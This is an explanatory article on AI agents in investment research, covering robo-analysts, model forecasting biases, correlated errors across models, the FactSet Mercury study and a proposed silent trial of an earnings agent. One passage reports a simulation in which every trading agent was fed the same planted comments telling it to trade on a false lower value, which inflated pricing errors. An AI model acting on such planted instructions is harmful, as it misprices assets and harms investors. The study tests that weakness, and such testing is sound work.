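People also get tired, and Xue and colleagues cite research in which an analyst's accuracy relative to other analysts fell by 0.225 standard deviations with each successive forecast in a day. A regression gives the same answer every time it is run on the same data, but a language model doesn't always. When Barton and colleagues repeated the same trading situations, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of them. Averaging several answers removes most of that randomness, but it multiplies the cost and doesn't remove errors the answers share.

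The evidence on incentives comes mostly from robo-analysts, programs that write research reports with some human help and long predate modern language models. *Human Versus Machine* (Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli, 2022) found that robo-analysts spread their ratings more evenly between buy, hold and sell than human analysts do. Robo-analysts were also less likely to recommend fashionable "glamour" stocks and companies that might bring in investment-banking business.

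Robo-analysts' buy recommendations also did well. LeCompte's *Robo vs. Traditional Analyst Stock Recommendations* reports that, in a 2020 draft of the study, portfolios built on them had an alpha of 6.9% for 2003–2018, against 1.2% for portfolios built on human analysts' buy recommendations. These figures exclude trading costs, which could be higher for the robo portfolio because robo-analysts revise their reports more often. But at 0.10% per purchase or sale, costs would cancel the 5.7-point lead only if the robo portfolio replaced about 11% more of its holdings every day than the human one, which seems unlikely.

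AIwire (2020) reports that the sell recommendations were less useful. Merkley also told i3 Invest that the sample contains whichever robo-analyst firms the data provider Thomson had licensed, and that people at such firms usually check for results that make no sense. The results therefore come from seven particular firms with human quality control.

Language models may not be free of analysts' biases. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites an experiment in which models copied the analyst ratings that researchers had put in their prompts. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which measured live trading calls from several models, found that the errors they shared leaned bullish. Someone who wants a second opinion on analysts' ratings should therefore keep them out of the prompt, or at least run the agent with and without them and compare the results.

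### What cheap analysis can earn

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how much reward for analysis a market can sustain. In their model, each investor decides whether to pay for information about an asset. Those who pay trade on it, which moves the price towards the asset's value. The others can then infer part of the information from the price, while random buying and selling hides the rest. As more investors pay, the price reveals more and the information is worth less to each buyer. Investors stop paying when the gain only just covers the cost, so the gain never falls to zero.

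Suppose research earns 2% a year before costs when hardly anyone does it, and the gain falls in a straight line to zero as the share of investors doing it rises to 100%. If research costs 1% of an investor's money each year, half of investors will do it and each will earn 1%, which just covers the cost. If language models cut the cost to 0.2%, 90% of investors will do it and the gain will fall to 0.2%. Investors who use a language model will break even, and any whose research still costs 1% will lose 0.8% a year.

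So the argument is much less encouraging for users of AI than it first appears. Some reward for analysis must remain, but on average it only pays for the work. To earn more, an investor needs lower costs than others or information they lack. Buying the same language model as everyone else provides neither, although early adopters can profit while prices adjust. The falling returns of Lopez-Lira and Tang's headline portfolio are consistent with that period being short.

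CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026) takes this reasoning further. It says language models partly and unevenly narrow the gap between investors who can process complex public documents and those who can't. It also concludes that prices come to reflect the dominant algorithmic reading of the news, which may make markets less predictable instead of more efficient. Nobody has yet measured whether markets are heading this way.

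### Patterns too weak to trade

A real pattern can still be unprofitable to trade. Wang's headline score, for example, predicted the next day's returns, but even low trading costs would have cancelled the profit.

*Can AI Agents Beat the Random Walk?* (Küçükoğlu, 2026) describes a learnability threshold, beyond which an agent can no longer use a pattern that statistical tests still detect. The underlying study, *Beyond Random Walks*, used simulated markets to compare a fixed trading rule with a learning agent that had been taught to imitate the rule. When the signal was weak relative to the noise, the agent stopped improving results while the rule kept working.

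That test was hard for the agent to win, because a perfect imitation can only tie with the original. The result shows that learning adds errors in a noisy market, which is a good reason to prefer a simple rule when one is available. A different learner might still have found something better.

By contrast, *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, a set of slides from May 2026, warns that a signal may exist even after a long period in which nothing works, because the sample may be too short or the model too simple or badly designed. The slides cite image recognition, where a standard measure of error fell from 26.2% to 15.3% with one breakthrough in 2012. A jump like that is probably harder in finance, where return patterns tend to weaken once investors trade on them.

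### Habits that models share with people and with each other

Forecasters often assume that a recent trend will continue. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, does the same. The model was given twelve months of returns for companies in the S&P 500, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. In a regression of its forecasts on past returns, the coefficient on the latest month was 0.394. This means that if one share returned 10 percentage points more last month than another with an otherwise identical history, the model's forecast for it was about 4 points higher. Actual monthly returns tend to reverse slightly. Earlier studies had found the same tendency in people and in GPT-4, and telling a model to reason rationally made little difference.

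Gao and colleagues then trained the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011. When they tested it on 2016–2024, the coefficient had changed to −0.120. The extra training cost only a few hundred dollars, but it requires access to the model's weights, which users of the leading commercial models don't have. Those users can still run the regression on their own agent's forecasts and subtract the excess. Correcting the tendency doesn't make the forecasts profitable, and an ordinary regression on last month's return could capture the same reversal at almost no cost. Wang's agents had a related weakness in that they preferred shares with good news and gained nothing from it.

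Models can also bet too much. Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes a game in which players bet on the direction of stocks and bonds. Claude and ChatGPT predicted the direction better than most human players, but the basic versions of all the AI models bet too aggressively, even though they sized their bets sensibly when betting on a biased coin. A team can avoid this problem by using the agent only to predict direction and setting position sizes with a fixed rule.

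Testing one agent can't reveal crowding, where many agents make similar trades. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then measured how similar the remaining parts were. Pairs of models that were more capable on general benchmarks were more alike on this measure (*t* = 3.9). Whether the same company had made both models was not significantly related to their similarity.

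When Ross and colleagues averaged more models, the variance of the remainder fell from 0.021 for one model to a floor of 0.010. This implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between the models, so ten models are worth only about two independent ones. An investor who gets the same answer about a share from three chatbots therefore has much less evidence than three independent answers would provide.

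Whether this harms the market depends on what the agents read. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with a known true value, and prices followed it more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. They then showed every agent the same eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times its level with random traders alone. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test was closer to a deliberate attack than to ordinary news.

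Evidence of herding from real markets is thin and mixed. *Unanimously Bullish* cites a study in which trading in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites Federal Reserve experiments in which agents herded less than people did, but none of the studies it reviews measured herding in live agent trading. *Agentic Trading* (2026) suggests that many agents with similar stop-loss orders could sell at once. Barton and colleagues' recalculation showed that automatic exits would have improved past trades, but it couldn't account for such simultaneous selling.

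### Human analysts against an AI analyst

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, compared an AI analyst with human analysts on the same companies. The AI used company disclosures and industry and economic data to forecast each share's return over the next twelve months, and it beat most human analysts. A combined version that also received the analysts' forecasts beat 57.8% of those forecasts and did better than the AI-only version in most years, as the researchers explain in IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023).

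Some of that 57.8% may come from correcting analysts' optimism. If their twelve-month return forecasts were 10 percentage points too high on average, and the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 points, subtracting 10 points from every forecast would beat the original 55% of the time. That correction uses no information about the companies. The fairest baseline for the combined model is therefore the analysts' forecasts with their average optimism subtracted.

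Differences between companies are more useful for dividing up the work. The AI did better when information was public and plentiful. People did better when the forecast depended on institutional knowledge, for example at companies that were in financial distress or had many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. In an early abstract of the study, Cao and colleagues reported that the AI did better at complex companies, but in their January 2022 draft they reported that people did better at complex companies with intangible assets. So intangible assets are a better guide than complexity in general.

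Combining people and the program also substantially reduced extreme errors, which count heavily under squared error.

Analysts caught up with the AI analyst after "alternative data" (sources outside company accounts, such as card-spending records) became available for a company, provided that their employers had built AI capabilities. People's advantage therefore depends partly on access to information that others lack. Samaya's chief executive gave a similar explanation for why its forecasts lost to analysts' forecasts for very big companies, which banks cover in private research. Current language models read far more than the AI analyst did, so the line between what people and programs do better has probably moved. But a program still can't use what a supplier tells an analyst in conversation unless someone writes it down.

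### When analysts get an AI tool

A team may do worse with a good tool than without it. In December 2023 the data company FactSet gave its subscribers Mercury, a language-model system that answers questions from FactSet's databases and draws charts, at no extra cost. Xue and colleagues treated the launch as a natural experiment, comparing how reports that cited FactSet changed afterward with how other reports changed over the same period. Their data covered 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024.

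The reports that cited FactSet became richer, with 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more analytical methods. Analysts were also more likely to publish within three days of an earnings announcement. But their forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. Xue and colleagues measured this as

accuracy = (median error of all analysts − this analyst's error) / standard deviation of all analysts' errors

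where the comparison group is everyone who forecast the same company's earnings in the past 90 days. The average in the sample was 0.435, since newer forecasts tend to beat older ones. The reports associated with FactSet lost 0.157 after the launch, or about a third of that lead. They also generated 21% less unusual trading volume, a sign that investors found less in them.

Accuracy fell mainly among busy analysts, who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several companies' forecasts on the same day. For the others, the effect was mostly insignificant. Xue and colleagues gave a random forest the information in the reports, plus company accounts and the recent consensus. The model's accuracy didn't fall after the launch, even for the busy analysts' reports. This suggests that the information was still good but that the analysts had too little time to check it and weigh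 conflicting signals.

The random forest trained on randomly chosen company-years, some later than those it forecast, so its slight overall lead over the analysts isn't reliable. Xue and colleagues also observed citations of FactSet, not use of Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to 50%, so the later group included analysts who weren't in the earlier one. The result still held when they classified analysts or brokerages instead of single reports, and they found no similar change for other data vendors.

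Another natural experiment found the opposite. Xue and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bertomeu and co-authors, which used Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT and found that access to AI improved analysts' accuracy. Xue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT mainly takes over routine tasks and frees up attention, while Mercury gives analysts more to read. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in country, length and period, and nobody has tested the two kinds of tool side by side. In a survey that Xue and colleagues cite, only 9% of analysts said that AI improved their forecast accuracy, and 55% had concerns about accuracy or bias.

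This kind of loss is easy to miss because more sources and faster reports are visible immediately, while accuracy takes months to measure. *The upside of AI for investment analysis* (Klement, 2026), a summary of the same study for investors, covers the richer, quicker reports but not the fall in accuracy.

### How bots compare with professional forecasters in general

Tournaments on general questions offer another comparison between people and programs. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

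| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons. In summer 2026 the *p*-value was 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the bots' true score could have been about 6 points above or below zero. The improvement since 2025 is much larger than 6 points, but the change from spring to summer is not.

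The tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and professionals still took the top four individual places. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar tie on another benchmark between AI models and people with exceptional forecasting records. These results make it more plausible that a good agent can match a good analyst on accuracy. They are weak evidence about trading, because an investor has to beat the market price, which already combines many people's and programs' forecasts.

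### A trial beside the present process

A research team that covers 150 companies could use the following steps to decide whether an agent should help with earnings forecasts.

1. Choose one task that the team already does and that produces many results quickly. Next-quarter earnings for 150 companies give 600 results a year. Share picking is a poor first choice, since it could take decades to show skill. List in advance the companies where people are likely to do better, such as those in distress, and score them separately.
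2. Write down the baselines and the error measure. The baselines should include the team's own forecasts and the consensus adjusted for each company's usual surprise, because companies habitually beat the consensus.
3. Fix the stopping date, for example after four earnings seasons. A team that tests after every season and stops as soon as *t* passes 2 in either direction will find a difference that doesn't exist about 13% of the time, instead of 5%.
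4. Run the agent silently. It forecasts at the same time as the analysts, and nobody on the team sees its answers. Analysts who saw them might copy them, and their errors would then no longer be independent.
5. Keep a record of the model version and the source of every input, and make the agent mark missing data instead of filling the gap. Lozovoy (2026), in *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process*, stresses traceable sources, clear rules and visible gaps. If the vendor replaces the model, start a new record.

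After four seasons, the team can count how often the agent correctly predicted whether a company's surprise would be above or below its sector's median. With a true hit rate of 55% and 600 nearly independent results, the expected *t* is 2.4. Comparing average errors will be a weaker test because there are only four seasonal averages. It can show that an agent is bad but can't distinguish between two forecasters of similar accuracy.

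The agent doesn't have to beat the analysts to be useful. If σ₁ is the typical error of the team's forecasts, σ₂ is the agent's, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the agent is

*w* = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the team typically misses by 10 cents and the agent by 12, with a correlation of 0.6. The best weight on the agent is then 28%, which gives a combined forecast that misses by 9.6 cents, a skill score of about 8% against the team alone. A plain average of the two misses by 9.8 cents and doesn't require estimating a weight from four seasons of data. The agent should get a positive weight whenever ρ is below σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.83 here. If the correlation were 0.9, the agent would add nothing. The formula assumes that neither forecast is too high or too low on average, so the team should correct any such bias first.

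A silent trial can't show how analysts will behave once they see the agent's work, and the FactSet study suggests that this can go badly. The team therefore needs a second stage in which it picks half the companies at random, lets the analysts use the agent for those, and compares final accuracy and hours worked with the other half. Analysts should still write down their own forecast before they open the agent's.

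Whether the agent pays for itself often depends on how much analyst time it saves. Suppose an earnings update takes an analyst three hours, an hour of the analyst's time costs the firm $150, and the agent costs $70,000 a year including data and maintenance. With 600 updates a year, the agent has to save about 47 minutes on each one to break even. The firm gains $110,000 a year if checking each of the agent's updates takes one hour, but loses $25,000 if it takes two and a half.

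Better investment returns could also cover the cost, and a fund with $100 million would need only an extra 0.07% a year. But no trial could detect a gain that small, so the team has to decide based on forecast errors and hours.
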